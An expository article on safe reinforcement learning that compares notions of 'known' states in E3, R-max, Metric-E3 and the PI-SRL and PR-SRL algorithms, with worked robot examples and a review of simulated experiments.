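# Known and unknown states in safe reinforcement learning, and the distance assumption behind them

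## Exploration, danger and three meanings of a known state

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, observes the results, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numerical scores. Safe reinforcement learning deals with the damage that can occur while the agent learns. A bad action may lose only a few points in a video game, but it can destroy a robot. Many methods for preventing such damage sort situations into "known" and "unknown" ones and restrict what the agent may do in the unknown ones. However, authors define "known" differently, and what a method can guarantee depends heavily on the definition.

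### A robot on a table

A small wheeled robot has to learn to drive across a large table to its charging dock. Its state is everything about its situation that affects what happens next. If it moves slowly enough that its speed can be ignored, the state is two coordinates for its position and an angle for its heading. An action is one of the choices open to it, such as a speed for each wheel over the next tenth of a second. The transition is the move from one state to the next. Wheels slip, so the same action from the same state can end in slightly different places, and a full description of the transition is a set of probabilities. The reward is the score after each step, such as 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. An episode is a single run, which starts when somebody puts the robot down and ends when it docks, falls off the table or runs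 out of time.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) use a finite MDP with $N$ states, $k$ actions, a probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ under action $a$, and a mean reward in each state between 0 and a maximum $R_{\max}$. They score a policy by its return, which is either the average reward over $T$ steps or a discounted sum $R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, where a factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent starts without knowing the probabilities or rewards and has to learn them by moving around.

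### Why trial and error breaks things

An agent that always takes the action that looks best so far can get stuck in mediocre behavior, so it also has to try actions whose value is uncertain. The simplest method is ε-greedy selection, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in its first chapter. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent takes the best action it has found, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the robot acts ten times a second, it takes a random action about once a second, and it is as likely to do so at the edge of the table as in the middle. The same text notes that a drone cannot freely crash thousands of times in the real world.

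García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, note that $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration may make a helicopter crash constantly. They add that, however $\varepsilon$ is tuned, random exploration without prior knowledge can label a state as bad only after visiting it and suffering the damage.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that bad actions may destroy an agent or trap it in states it cannot leave. It adds that a strategy that explores coherently over many steps could do more harm than random actions, because it can carry a bad plan through to the end. Engineers often prevent such failures with a hard-coded override, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the possible failures are few and the designers can list them in advance. *Curiosity Killed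 or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) is more pessimistic. It considers environments where the agent could be destroyed at any time, and calls its theorem a "fundamental negative result" for safe exploration. It concludes that familiar goals for a learning agent are unsuitable in these environments and that researchers need to specify what they want instead.

García and Fernández, following earlier work by Geibel and colleagues, define danger precisely using a set $\Phi$ of error states. These are terminal states in which the episode ends with damage to the agent, the learning system or something outside it. A separate set $\Gamma$ contains the terminal states in which an episode ends normally. For the robot, lying on the floor is in $\Phi$ and sitting in the dock is in $\Gamma$. The risk of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$, written $\rho^\pi(s)$, is the probability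 that a run starting at $s$ and following $\pi$ ends in an error state. It is 1 in $\Phi$ and 0 in $\Gamma$, and it depends on the policy everywhere else.

Damage can be unavoidable from a state that is not itself an error state. If speed is part of the state, a robot rolling at full speed towards the edge from one centimetre away is still undamaged, but no choice of wheel speeds will save it. So it makes sense to call a state safe only if it lies outside $\Phi$ and some policy available to the robot keeps the risk from there negligible.

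### From "visited" to "near a visited state"

The agent on the table practically never returns to exactly the same state, whereas an agent in a board game often does. Its position and heading on the table are real numbers, and if wheel slip spreads the next state smoothly over a small region, the probability of landing exactly on any of the finitely many earlier states is zero.

Even if sensor readings are rounded, an agent that trusted only the exact states it had been in would trust almost none. Suppose the table measures one metre by one metre and the sensors resolve a tenth of a millimetre and a tenth of a degree. That gives $10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3{,}600$ distinct readings, or 360 billion. A robot that recorded ten new ones every second would need more than 1,100 years to record them all.

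Experience therefore has to count for the surroundings of a visited state as well, and "surroundings" calls for a distance. In mathematics a metric is a function $d$ that assigns a number to any two points and satisfies four conditions for all $x$, $y$ and $z$:

- $d(x,x) = 0$;
- $d(x,y) > 0$ whenever $x$ and $y$ differ;
- $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$;
- $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through $y$ never shortens the trip.

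The standard example is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points:

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_j (x_j - y_j)^2}.$$

Two spots on the table at (10, 20) and (13, 24) centimetres are $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ centimetres apart. Including the heading in the sum requires choosing how many degrees count as one centimetre, which the axioms do not determine.

A rule such as "every state within three centimetres of a visited one counts as known" turns a finite list of states the robot has visited into a region with infinitely many states. Treating the unvisited states in that region as known is an inference, and it holds only to the extent that similar actions in similar states have similar effects.

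### Three things that "known" can mean

In the oldest usage, a state is known when the agent has tried each action there often enough that its estimates of the transition probabilities and the payoff are close to the true values. A state can be known in this sense and still be dangerous.

"Known" can also mean familiar, or close to something in memory. In García and Fernández's PI-SRL algorithm, a state is known if the nearest stored state lies within a threshold distance of it. One stored case is enough, so familiarity takes far less experience to acquire than a good estimate. The algorithm then treats familiar states as free of danger, because García and Fernández assume that known states and error states do not overlap.

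Finally, "known" can mean certified safe. The agent or its designer has an argument that the state meets a safety condition, usually with high probability. The argument usually relies on a bound on how quickly conditions can change from one place to the next, and it can cover unvisited states.

The robot can be in four kinds of places, depending on whether it has been there before and whether the place is safe.

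| | Safe | Not safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Visited** | The middle of the table, which the robot has crossed hundreds of times with every action it has | A wet patch by the edge, where the robot slides off one time in three whatever it does. It has crossed the patch once and stayed on |
| **Not visited** | The far half of the table, with the same dry surface and no edge nearby | The air just past the edge, two centimetres from a spot where the robot has stood |

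With a three-centimetre threshold, the middle of the table is both familiar and well estimated, and a certificate for it should be easy to get. The wet patch is familiar, because memory holds a state at distance zero, but badly estimated, because one lucky crossing is very little evidence about a one-in-three chance of falling. A sound certificate would have to exclude it. The far half of the table is neither familiar nor well estimated, yet a designer who supplied a map could certify it before the robot moved. The worst case is the spot past the edge, which the distance rule classes as known, although the robot has never been there and being there means a fall.

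The table leaves out states that are both well estimated and deadly. A state can be both if the robot has gone over the edge often enough to measure the probability of falling. The classic algorithms aim for estimates that accurate.

### Counting visits: E3 and R-max

Kearns and Singh wanted a guarantee that a learner comes close to the best possible return after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their algorithm, Explicit Explore or Exploit or E3, keeps statistics for each state and sorts states into known ones, states with some visits but too few, and states with no visits. In a state that is not yet known, the agent performs "balanced wandering", which means that it takes whichever action it has tried least often there. The state becomes known once the agent has executed every action in it at least

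$$m_{\text{known}} = O\!\left(\left(\frac{N\,T\,G^T_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{4} \mathrm{Var}_{\max} \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

times. Here $G^T_{\max}$ is the largest possible $T$-step return, $\mathrm{Var}_{\max}$ the largest variance of the payoffs, $\varepsilon$ the error the user will tolerate, and $\delta$ the tolerated probability that the estimates fail. There are only $N$ states to fill up, so the wandering cannot go on forever without making some state known.

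Whenever the agent is in a known state, it makes two plans using a reduced model. This model contains the known states plus one extra state, which represents all other states and which the agent can never leave. In the exploitation plan, the known states give their estimated rewards and the extra state gives zero. In the exploration plan, the extra state gives $R_{\max}$ and the known states give zero, so the best plan is the one most likely to take the agent out of the known states.

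One of the two plans is always good enough. Suppose that no policy confined to the known states comes within $\alpha$ of the best achievable $T$-step return. Then the best policy must get at least $\alpha$ of its expected return from paths that leave the known states. No path has a return greater than $G^T_{\max}$, so the best policy must leave the known states with probability at least $\alpha / G^T_{\max}$. The exploration plan will therefore find a policy that leaves them with similar probability.

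R-max gets the same effect from a single plan. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, state it for two-player games, of which an MDP is the special case where the opponent has only one move. Every combination of state and action carries a flag that starts at "unknown". In the agent's model, every unknown action pays $R_{\max}$ and leads to a fictitious state where everything pays $R_{\max}$ for ever. The agent simply follows the best plan for this rosy model. Either the plan really does earn near-optimal reward, or it soon runs into unknown actions and yields data. The flag flips to "known" when the agent has recorded

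$$K_1 = \max\!\left(\left\lceil\left(\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{3}\right\rceil,\ \left\lceil -6\ln^3\!\frac{\delta}{6Nk^2}\right\rceil\right) + 1$$

outcomes of that action, and from then on the model uses the observed frequencies.

For a table divided into 100 squares, a plan of 20 steps, an $R_{\max}$ of 1 and an accepted error of 0.1, the first term is $80{,}000^3$, or about 500 trillion tries of each action in each square. That is a worst-case figure, and an engineer would choose a far smaller threshold and give up the proof. But even a threshold of ten is dangerous at the edge of the table. After the first fall, R-max corrects the immediate payoff of "drive forward" in that square. Until the action has been tried ten times there, the model still predicts that it leads to the fictitious state with maximum reward. If somebody puts the robot back on the table, R-max can therefore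 still rate driving over the edge highly.

### Optimism and pessimism

Optimism about unknown states is sensible for efficient learning, and Brafman and Tennenholtz formally justified what had been a popular trick. An agent that wrongly expects a high payoff somewhere goes there and corrects the mistake, but one that wrongly expects a low payoff stays away and never finds out.

This argument assumes that the agent survives the correction. Kearns and Singh remark that a learner scored on its long-run average can recover from its "youthful mistakes", which is true of low early payoffs but not of permanent damage such as a broken axle. Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss a case where a wrong first action puts the agent in a state of very low value. They answer that an algorithm without prior knowledge cannot be expected to guess the right action before it has compared the others. They regard their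 results as mainly interesting where every state is reachable from every other. Their formal definition explains this restriction, because it measures a policy's value from the worst starting state. If one of the states is a wreck that earns nothing for ever, every policy has value zero, and so every policy trivially meets a guarantee of coming close to the best value.

Safe exploration replaces the default optimism about unknown states with pessimism. If one of those states is fatal, wrongly assuming it is safe ends the robot's future, while wrongly assuming a safe state is dangerous means a longer route to the dock. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) shows the contrast in small grid worlds. An explorer adapted from R-max greedily seeks new cells. Its second move happens to be safe, but its third is not, and it gets stuck. The safe explorer loses a little time because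 it puts off a diagonal move, which was in fact harmless, until it has seen more of the map.

A purely pessimistic agent would never leave its starting point, so methods differ in how they let it explore. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) stays close to E3. A known state is still a well estimated one, but each action now also has a cost, and the expected discounted total of the costs must stay within a budget. For unknown states, the planner considers all transition models within a certain distance of the current estimate and plans for the one with the highest expected cost. The agent explores unknown states as in E3 until it risks exceeding the budget, and then an escape policy returns it to known states as fast as possible. The analysis assumes a limited "diameter", meaning that from any state, some policy can reach any other state in a bounded expected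 number of actions. A robot broken by a fall can't return to its earlier states, which violates that assumption, so the guarantee fits costs that add up, such as wear and energy use, better than it fits falls.

An agent can also be optimistic about reward while being cautious about safety. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) tests a variant called Safe R-Max, in which the agent still expects the maximum reward from poorly understood actions but may choose only among actions in an estimated safe set. "Known" here means certified safe and limits where the agent may go, while "unknown" means badly estimated and guides its exploration within those limits.

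### Known states in a metric space

E3 and R-max count visits to individual states, so neither works on the continuous table, and Kearns and Singh left very large state spaces to future work. *Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003) explains why dividing the table into square cells and treating each cell as one state breaks the Markov property. Near a corner where three or more cells meet, the same action from the same cell leads into different neighbouring cells depending on exactly where the robot stands, so the cell alone no longer determines the probabilities of what comes next.

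Metric-E3 instead leaves the states as they are and shares experience between neighbouring state-action pairs, which requires a distance between pairs. A pair $(s,a)$ is known when the agent has at least $m$ earlier experiences within distance $\alpha$ of it. As in E3, the purpose is a good estimate, but the estimate can now come from nearby pairs, so a pair can become known without the agent ever having tried it.

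Everything rests on two assumptions. The Local Modeling Assumption says that there is a procedure which, given $m$ experiences within $\alpha$ of $(s,a)$, produces a next-state distribution $\hat P$ with

$$\sum_{s'} \left|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \alpha$$

and a reward that is also correct to within $\alpha$. The next state itself need not be anywhere near $s$. The Approximate Planning Assumption says that there is a planner which, given a model it can sample from, returns a policy within $\beta$ of the best $T$-step return. Kakade and colleagues treat both procedures as black boxes, so what they offer is a proof about exploration and not a program ready to run on a robot.

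Their distance also need not be a true metric. It must be symmetric and zero from a pair to itself, but it may violate the triangle inequality. Their example is a robot with a camera in a maze, where two positions are at distance 0 if one is visible from the other and at infinite distance otherwise. If B is visible from A and C is visible from B, but a corner hides C from A, the detour through B has length zero while the direct distance from A to C is infinite. A single look ($m = 1$) then makes a whole corridor known. They concede that predictions probably get worse with range, and suggest adding a multiple of the Euclidean distance.

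In the algorithm, the agent moves at random until it is in a state with at least one known action. It then computes an exploitation plan and an exploration plan, as E3 does. If the exploration plan's value exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the agent follows it for $T$ steps and starts over. Otherwise it stops and returns the exploitation plan.

In place of the number of states, the bound contains the covering number $N(\alpha)$. A cover is a set of pairs such that every pair in the space lies within $\alpha$ of a member, and $N(\alpha)$ is the size of the largest cover from which no member is removable. In the camera example it is the largest number of positions in the maze of which no two can see each other. The proof that exploration ends is easy to follow for $m = 1$. Put each unknown pair on a list as the agent meets it. An unknown pair is by definition farther than $\alpha$ from everything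 earlier, so no two entries on the list are within $\alpha$ of each other, and such a list cannot grow beyond $N(\alpha)$. For general $m$ the limit is $mN(\alpha)$. Provided that $\epsilon > \alpha(T+1)$, with probability $1-\delta$ the agent stops after at most

$$\frac{T\,m\,N(\alpha)}{\epsilon - \alpha(T+1)}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\,N(\alpha)$$

actions, holding a policy whose average reward is within $\epsilon + 2\beta + 2\alpha(T+1)$ of the best. The size of the state space does not appear. On a continuous space with a finite covering number, plain E3 would need infinitely many samples and Metric-E3 needs finitely many.

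For a planning horizon of 20 steps, $m = 5$, a covering number of 1,000, $\alpha = 0.001$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 3.8 million actions. Up to 5,000 of the state-action pairs the agent meets along the way may be unknown, and any of them could take the robot over the edge. The assumptions and the theorem don't rule this out, because Kakade and colleagues aimed for efficient learning and didn't address damage. Later work, such as *Zooming for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Touati, Ali Taiga and Bellemare, 2020), also aimed for efficient learning in continuous spaces. García and Fernández also use distance to past experience to decide what is known, but in unknown states their agent follows a baseline policy that they assume to be safe, instead of moving at random as Metric-E3 does.

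## Known and unknown states by distance to stored experience: the PI-SRL algorithm

PI-SRL, short for Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning, needs a controller that can already do the task without accidents, even if badly. García and Fernández call this controller the baseline behaviour. It could be a human, but in their experiments it was always a program. The agent first learns to copy the baseline, then tries small variations on the copied actions and keeps those that improve its results. When the agent's state is too far from every state in its memory, the baseline chooses the actions until the agent is again close to a state it has stored.

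### The case-base and the known region

The memory is a case-base $B = \{c_1, \dots, c_\eta\}$. The term comes from case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by looking up similar old ones. Each case is a triple $\langle s_i, a_i, V(s_i) \rangle$ of a state the agent has been in, an action to take there, and an estimate of the return from that state.

When the agent arrives in a state $s$, it finds the nearest stored state by Euclidean distance. If that distance is at most the density threshold $\theta$, then $s$ is known, in the sense of familiar, and the agent uses the action stored with that nearest state. If the distance is larger, $s$ is unknown and the agent has no stored action to use. The known set $\Omega$ is therefore the union of overlapping balls of radius $\theta$ around the stored states, and the unknown set $\Upsilon$ is everything else.

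García and Fernández turn this into a risk function:

$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_i d(s, s_i) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

(At a distance of exactly $\theta$ their two definitions disagree, since the state is known but has risk 1. In a continuous space this hardly matters.)

A risk of 1 means only that no stored case is near enough to the state, which may be harmless. A risk of 0 is a much stronger claim. García and Fernández define a case-based policy as safe if, from any known starting state, it only ever leads to known states that are not error states. They assume that their policy is safe in this sense, and the algorithm never checks it. A check would have to cover every point in the ball around each case, and the agent has stored only the centres.

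### Risk as a probability, and what it costs to learn

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use the word for $\rho^\pi(s)$, the probability of ending in an error state. They look for good policies whose risk stays below a limit that the user chooses, and they applied their method to a feed tank with random inflows upstream of a distillation column. Their learning algorithm works with a weighted combination of return and risk, which García and Fernández write as

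$$V_\xi^\pi(s) = \xi V^\pi(s) - \rho^\pi(s).$$

With $\xi = 0$ the agent looks only for the least risky policy. With a large $\xi$ it pays almost no attention to risk.

This is much closer to what the owner of a robot wants to know. But García and Fernández point out that the agent has to visit error states repeatedly to learn $\rho$. If a policy crashes in one episode out of a thousand, the agent needs thousands of episodes and several crashes to estimate $\rho$ even roughly.

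The agent can compute the distance-based $\varrho$ as soon as it has stored one case, without needing any crashes. However, $\varrho$ measures only how familiar a state is and doesn't estimate danger.

### Copying the baseline

In a helicopter simulator, García and Fernández tried to copy a controller by recording everything it did and then, in each new state, repeating the action from the most similar recorded state. After 100 episodes of 6,000 steps they had 600,000 cases, but the resulting policy kept crashing the helicopter. They attributed the crashes to small errors, since the repeated action is never quite the one the controller would choose in the new state. These errors add up over an episode and carry the helicopter to states far from any recorded one, where the action from the most similar recorded state can be badly wrong.

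In the first step of PI-SRL, the agent starts with an empty memory. In a known state, it performs the stored action. In an unknown state, the agent takes the baseline's action and stores the state and action as a new case with a provisional value of 0. If the memory exceeds $\eta$ cases, the agent deletes the ones it has used least often.

At first the baseline chooses nearly every action. In the car-parking and pole-balancing tasks described below, the agent rarely needed it after 40 to 50 episodes. For the helicopter, a memory limited to 49,735 cases, about a twelfth of the failed recording, was enough for a copy that did not crash. How the cases are collected probably matters as much as their number. A plain recording contains only states that the baseline reaches. In PI-SRL the agent already chooses some of the actions during collection, so the baseline also supplies actions for states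 reached through the copy's mistakes.

The threshold comes from a run of the baseline through states $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$:

$$\theta = \frac{d(s_1,s_2) + d(s_2,s_3) + \dots + d(s_{n-1},s_n)}{n-1}.$$

So $\theta$ is the average distance the baseline covers in one time step, and a state is known if it lies within that distance of a stored state. This scale is convenient but unrelated to where the danger lies. If the same controller ran at twice the frequency, successive states would be about half as far apart, so $\theta$, the radius of each ball, would roughly halve even though the robot and its surroundings had not changed. García and Fernández warn that with a wrong $\theta$, the algorithm can mistake an unknown state for a known one and so cause damage.

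The memory limit $\eta$ comes from several runs of the baseline. The $n$ states of the first run count as stored. For each time step $i$, the designer finds the greatest distance between the first run's state and the states of the other runs at the same step, and allows one more case for every full $\theta$ in that distance:

$$\eta = n + \sum_i \left\lfloor \frac{\max_j d(s_{0i}, s_{ji})}{\theta} \right\rfloor.$$

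If every run is identical, the sum is zero and $n$ cases are enough. The noisier the task, the more cases the agent may keep. The formula treats the runs as if they spread out along a single line, so it can underestimate the number of cases needed to cover twelve dimensions. García and Fernández present all these settings as heuristics.

### Adding noise and updating the memory

The copied policy performs at best about as well as the baseline, so in the second step the agent tries to improve it. The agent first runs the copied policy for several episodes and sets the value of each case to the average discounted return that followed the first visit to its state.

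The agent then starts to explore. In a known state, it draws its action from a normal distribution centred on the stored action $a_i$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the risk parameter. In an unknown state, it follows the baseline without added noise. During the episode, it keeps a list of provisional cases. For a known state, it records the *stored* state, its value and the new, noisy action. For an unknown state, it records the present state and the baseline's action, and at the end of the episode it sets the case's value to the return that followed.

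The agent may never add most of this list to its memory, because it learns from an episode only if the total reward is within a margin $\Theta$ of the best total so far. García and Fernández set the margin to 5% of the best total. In the helicopter task, where all totals are negative, a best total of −13,940 means that the agent learns only from episodes above −14,637. This keeps crashes and other bad episodes from degrading the memory.

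After a good episode, the agent computes for each known state on the list

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the noisy action and $s'$ the state that followed. A positive $\delta$ means that things went better than the stored value predicted. In that case the noisy action replaces the old one, and $V(s)$ rises by $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. If $\delta$ is zero or negative, the case stays as it was. Unknown states from a good episode go into the memory as new cases. If there are then more than $\eta$ cases, the agent again deletes the least used.

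García and Fernández acknowledge that the replacement rule can be seen as risk-seeking, because only better-than-expected outcomes count. In a noisy task, a lucky gust of wind could cause the algorithm to store an action that is worse on average. The rule for adding cases also requires little evidence. After the baseline has passed through a state once, in an episode that went well, every state within $\theta$ of it counts as known and the agent adds noise there.

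There is no formula for $\sigma$. The recommended procedure is to start at $9 \times 10^{-7}$ and raise it until the policy is good enough or there is too much damage. This search is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real robot it would be expensive to continue until there is too much damage.

### A ledge inside the threshold

Suppose a robot moves along a line, with positions in metres. The baseline has driven it from 0 to 0.4 and on to 0.9, where it stopped. The two moves were 0.4 and 0.5 long, so $\theta = 0.45$. The balls around the three stored positions form a known region from −0.45 to 1.35. Position 1.2 is known because it is 0.3 from the nearest stored state, while position 1.5 is unknown because it is 0.6 away.

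Suppose there is a ledge at 1.1 metres, and the robot falls if it goes any farther. Position 1.2, like every position between 1.1 and 1.35, is still known and has risk 0, but being there is fatal. This happens even though the baseline was perfectly safe and the designer applied the formula correctly.

How soon the robot finds out depends on $\sigma$. At 0.9 the stored action is to stay put. If $\sigma$ is 0.01 metres, a fall takes a random push of twenty standard deviations, which will not happen. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 metres, a fall takes a push of only two standard deviations, which happens about once in 44 steps.

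The robot can also fall without any exploration noise. Say a wheel slips and it ends up at 0.62. The nearest stored state is 0.4, at a distance of 0.22, while 0.9 is 0.28 away. The stored action for 0.4 is to move forward half a metre, so the robot drives to 1.12 and over the ledge. The baseline might well have driven just 0.28 metres and stopped at 0.9 as before. Again the state was known, and the copied action caused a fall that a different action would have avoided.

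### Four simulated tasks

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks, choosing ones where Euclidean distance had already worked for other researchers.

| | Variables (state / action) | What counts as a failure | $\theta$ | $\eta$ | $\sigma$ with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 3 / 1 | Hitting the wall or the obstacle | 0.01 | 207 | $9 \times 10^{-2}$ |
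| Pole-balancing | 4 / 1 | Pole more than 12° from upright, or cart more than 2.4 m off centre | 0.02 | 12,572 | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Helicopter hovering | 12 / 4 | Crash | 0.3 | 49,735 | $9 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Business simulator | 12 / 10 | Losses above 10% of net assets | 100 | 513 | 90 |

García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with two other methods. One was an evolutionary algorithm that had won the helicopter event of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. It starts from neural networks that imitate safe controllers and allows only small changes from one generation to the next. The other was Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which García and Fernández had to adapt to continuous actions. They started it from the same copied policy.

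In the car parking task, a car four metres long moves at a constant speed and must get around an obstacle into a garage. The agent controls only the steering, as a number between −1 and 1. The car covers half a metre per step, so the reported $\theta$ of 0.01 presumably refers to rescaled coordinates. García and Fernández added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every steering command to make the task less predictable.

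At $\sigma = 9 \times 10^{-4}$ and $\sigma = 0$ there were no failures, but performance stayed close to the baseline's. At $\sigma = 9 \times 10^{-2}$ PI-SRL got its highest total reward, 3,053 over 500 trials, or about 6.1 per trial against 4.75 for the baseline. But the agent also collided with something in 78.8 of the 500 trials on average, almost one in six. At $\sigma = 9 \times 10^{-1}$ there were far more collisions and less reward. The evolutionary algorithm ended up performing about as well as the best PI-SRL setting but had more collisions. With Geibel and Wysotzki's method, at the setting that favoured return, the agent kept driving into the wall.

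The failure-free result at $9 \times 10^{-4}$ is less impressive than it looks, because exploration added almost nothing to the noise already in the steering. Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding exploration noise of 0.0009 to steering noise of 0.1 increases the total by about 0.004%. The agent was in effect driving the copied route. With $\sigma = 0.09$, the total rises from 0.1 to about 0.135, and this fairly modest increase took the car from no collisions to nearly 79.

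Another experiment supports this reading. García and Fernández raised the steering noise from 0.1 to 0.3 for the second step only and set $\sigma$ to 0. The copied policy, which had never failed before, now collided repeatedly. With still more noise, it collided in every episode. So $\sigma$ governs only the risk the agent adds on purpose, and a robot whose wheels start to slip more than they did during copying can fail even at "zero risk". Performance improved slightly in this experiment because the noise sometimes moved the car onto a better path and the agent stored what the baseline did there.

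In the high-risk runs, the known region changed as the agent added and deleted cases. At first it followed the baseline's long path around the upper side of the obstacle. After 50 trials, the path was shorter and closer to the obstacle. After 100, there was also an even shorter path along the lower side, and after 200, the agent had deleted the cases for the upper path. The states along the upper side were then unknown again, although the car had driven through them many times without an accident.

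**Pole-balancing.** The agent pushes a cart to balance a pole on it for up to 10,000 steps. The baseline scored 9,292 per episode, and the copy 9,230. Plain recording averaged 8,055 and in most cases dropped the pole or ran off the track. At $\sigma = 9 \times 10^{-5}$, PI-SRL earned more reward and failed less often than the evolutionary algorithm. Geibel and Wysotzki's method needed about 6,000 episodes to learn its risk function. After that, with $\xi = 0$, it failed less often but performed poorly.

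Failures became rarer with time, even at the high-risk setting. García and Fernández counted 126 in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the following 8,000, so the rate per trial fell by more than half. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is in the centre, which is also the state farthest from failure. As the agent improved, the known region contracted around that state. In the car-parking task, by contrast, better driving meant passing closer to the obstacle. Whether learning makes the agent safer therefore depends on where the rewards are, which the distance rule does not affect.

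In the helicopter task, the agent tries to hover at a fixed point in changing wind. The helicopter counts as crashed if it drifts more than 20 metres away, moves faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, tilts more than 30 degrees from the target orientation or spins too fast. The baseline scored −78,036 per episode and the copy scored −85,130.

PI-SRL had no crashes over 5,000 episodes at $\sigma = 9 \times 10^{-4}$ or below. García and Fernández call the performance at these settings weak, but the total reward at $9 \times 10^{-4}$ works out to about −36,000 per episode, less than half the baseline's penalty. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the method can improve a controller without causing crashes. At $9 \times 10^{-3}$ the total rose to about −15,100, with a small number of crashes. The evolutionary algorithm did slightly better, at about −14,300, but crashed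 significantly more often. Its crashes all came early in training, while PI-SRL's came later. Geibel and Wysotzki's method had more crashes and less reward than PI-SRL at every setting of $\xi$.

García and Fernández also started the second step from worse policies. When the initial policy crashed occasionally, the agent crashed more at the beginning but still reached a near-optimal policy. The agent got stuck at a mediocre level, with many failures, when the initial policy crashed in nearly every episode.

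**Business simulator.** The agent runs a company against five hand-coded competitors for 52 rounds. Each round, it sets ten variables, such as price and advertising. The copy made an average profit of 4.02 million euros per episode, compared with 5.24 million for the baseline. Plain recording did almost as well here, at 3.98 million. The agent never went bankrupt at $\sigma = 9$ or below. It earned the most at $\sigma = 90$, with a few bankruptcies, and at $\sigma = 900$ it went bankrupt more often and earned less. Geibel and Wysotzki's method never learned its risk function in this task because the company didn't go bankrupt often enough.

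### What the experiments leave open

In all four tasks, the setting with the highest reward also produced failures, so the user of PI-SRL has to choose how much damage to accept for an improvement. García and Fernández call the algorithm completely safe only if it stops after the first step. They regard visits to dangerous unknown regions as inevitable once exploration starts. They add that where the edge of the known region coincides with the edge of the error region, the algorithm would often "explore" into error states.

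Even "completely safe" seems too strong for the first step. The claim depends on a safe baseline, noise that does not increase later, and copied actions that work throughout each ball. The robot at 0.62 had done no exploring. No accidents occurred during copying in the plotted car-parking and pole-balancing runs, which is good evidence about those simulators.

It is also hard to tell how much of PI-SRL's advantage over the other methods comes from the distance rule, because PI-SRL can call on a safe controller in the middle of an episode. Geibel and Wysotzki's method started from the copied policy but had no such help afterwards. García and Fernández did not include an agent that handed over to the baseline equally often but at random moments, which would have been an informative comparison.

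They list further conditions for using the method. A baseline must exist, and a memory of manageable size must be able to imitate it. Nearby states must have similar optimal actions, and similar actions in similar states must have similar effects. They suggest extending the method by adjusting $\sigma$ to the distance between the known region and the error region, or by adding a mechanism that detects when a known state can lead directly to an error state. Either extension would need information about where the error states are, and the distance rule was designed to work without that information.

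### PR-SRL: a gradual risk function

García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the problem and attributed it to the abrupt jump in the risk function. A PI-SRL agent acts on its own until it crosses the threshold. If the helicopter is about to hit the ground by then, the baseline takes over too late and only postpones the crash.

Their new algorithm, PR-SRL, replaces the jump with an S-shaped curve. With $d$ for the distance to the nearest stored state, the risk is

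$$\varrho(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{\frac{k}{\theta}\left(d + \frac{\theta}{k} - \theta\right)}}.$$

(The published formula has a minus sign in front of $\theta/k$, but the paper's explanation that the term shifts the curve to the left requires a plus sign.) At each step, the agent now follows the baseline with probability equal to the risk, $\varrho(s)$, and otherwise takes the stored action with Gaussian noise.

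The parameter $k$ sets the steepness of the curve. With $k = 6$, the agent hands over to the baseline in 12% of steps at half the threshold distance, 73% at the threshold and 98% at one and a half times the threshold. With $k = 1$, it hands over half the time even when its current state exactly matches a stored one. As $k$ grows, the curve approaches the earlier step function.

PR-SRL also drops the copying step. It starts with an empty memory, so the baseline controls the first episodes and the agent gradually takes over. García and Fernández tested this change separately by running PI-SRL with an empty memory. It started more slowly but reached similar performance with a similar number of failures. The improvements they report for PR-SRL therefore come from the new risk function.

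They tested it on the helicopter and the business simulator, varying $k$ and keeping $\sigma$ fixed for each task. In ten helicopter runs of 5,000 episodes each, there were no crashes at $k = 1$, 3 or 6, but crashes reappeared at $k = 12$. At $k = 6$ the reward was about the same as PI-SRL's. Over 100 episodes of the business simulator, there were no bankruptcies up to $k = 6$ and some at $k = 12$. Low values of $k$ reduced reward in both tasks because the agent relied too much on a mediocre baseline.

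Without the shift to the left, the helicopter still crashed. At $k = 12$, the agent treated an average of 122 states per episode as known, and so explored in them, even though they were beyond the threshold. The shift reduced this to 47, but it also raised the number of known states in which the agent unnecessarily followed the baseline from 483 to 739, out of 6,000 steps. Part of the gain in safety may therefore come from the baseline flying more often.

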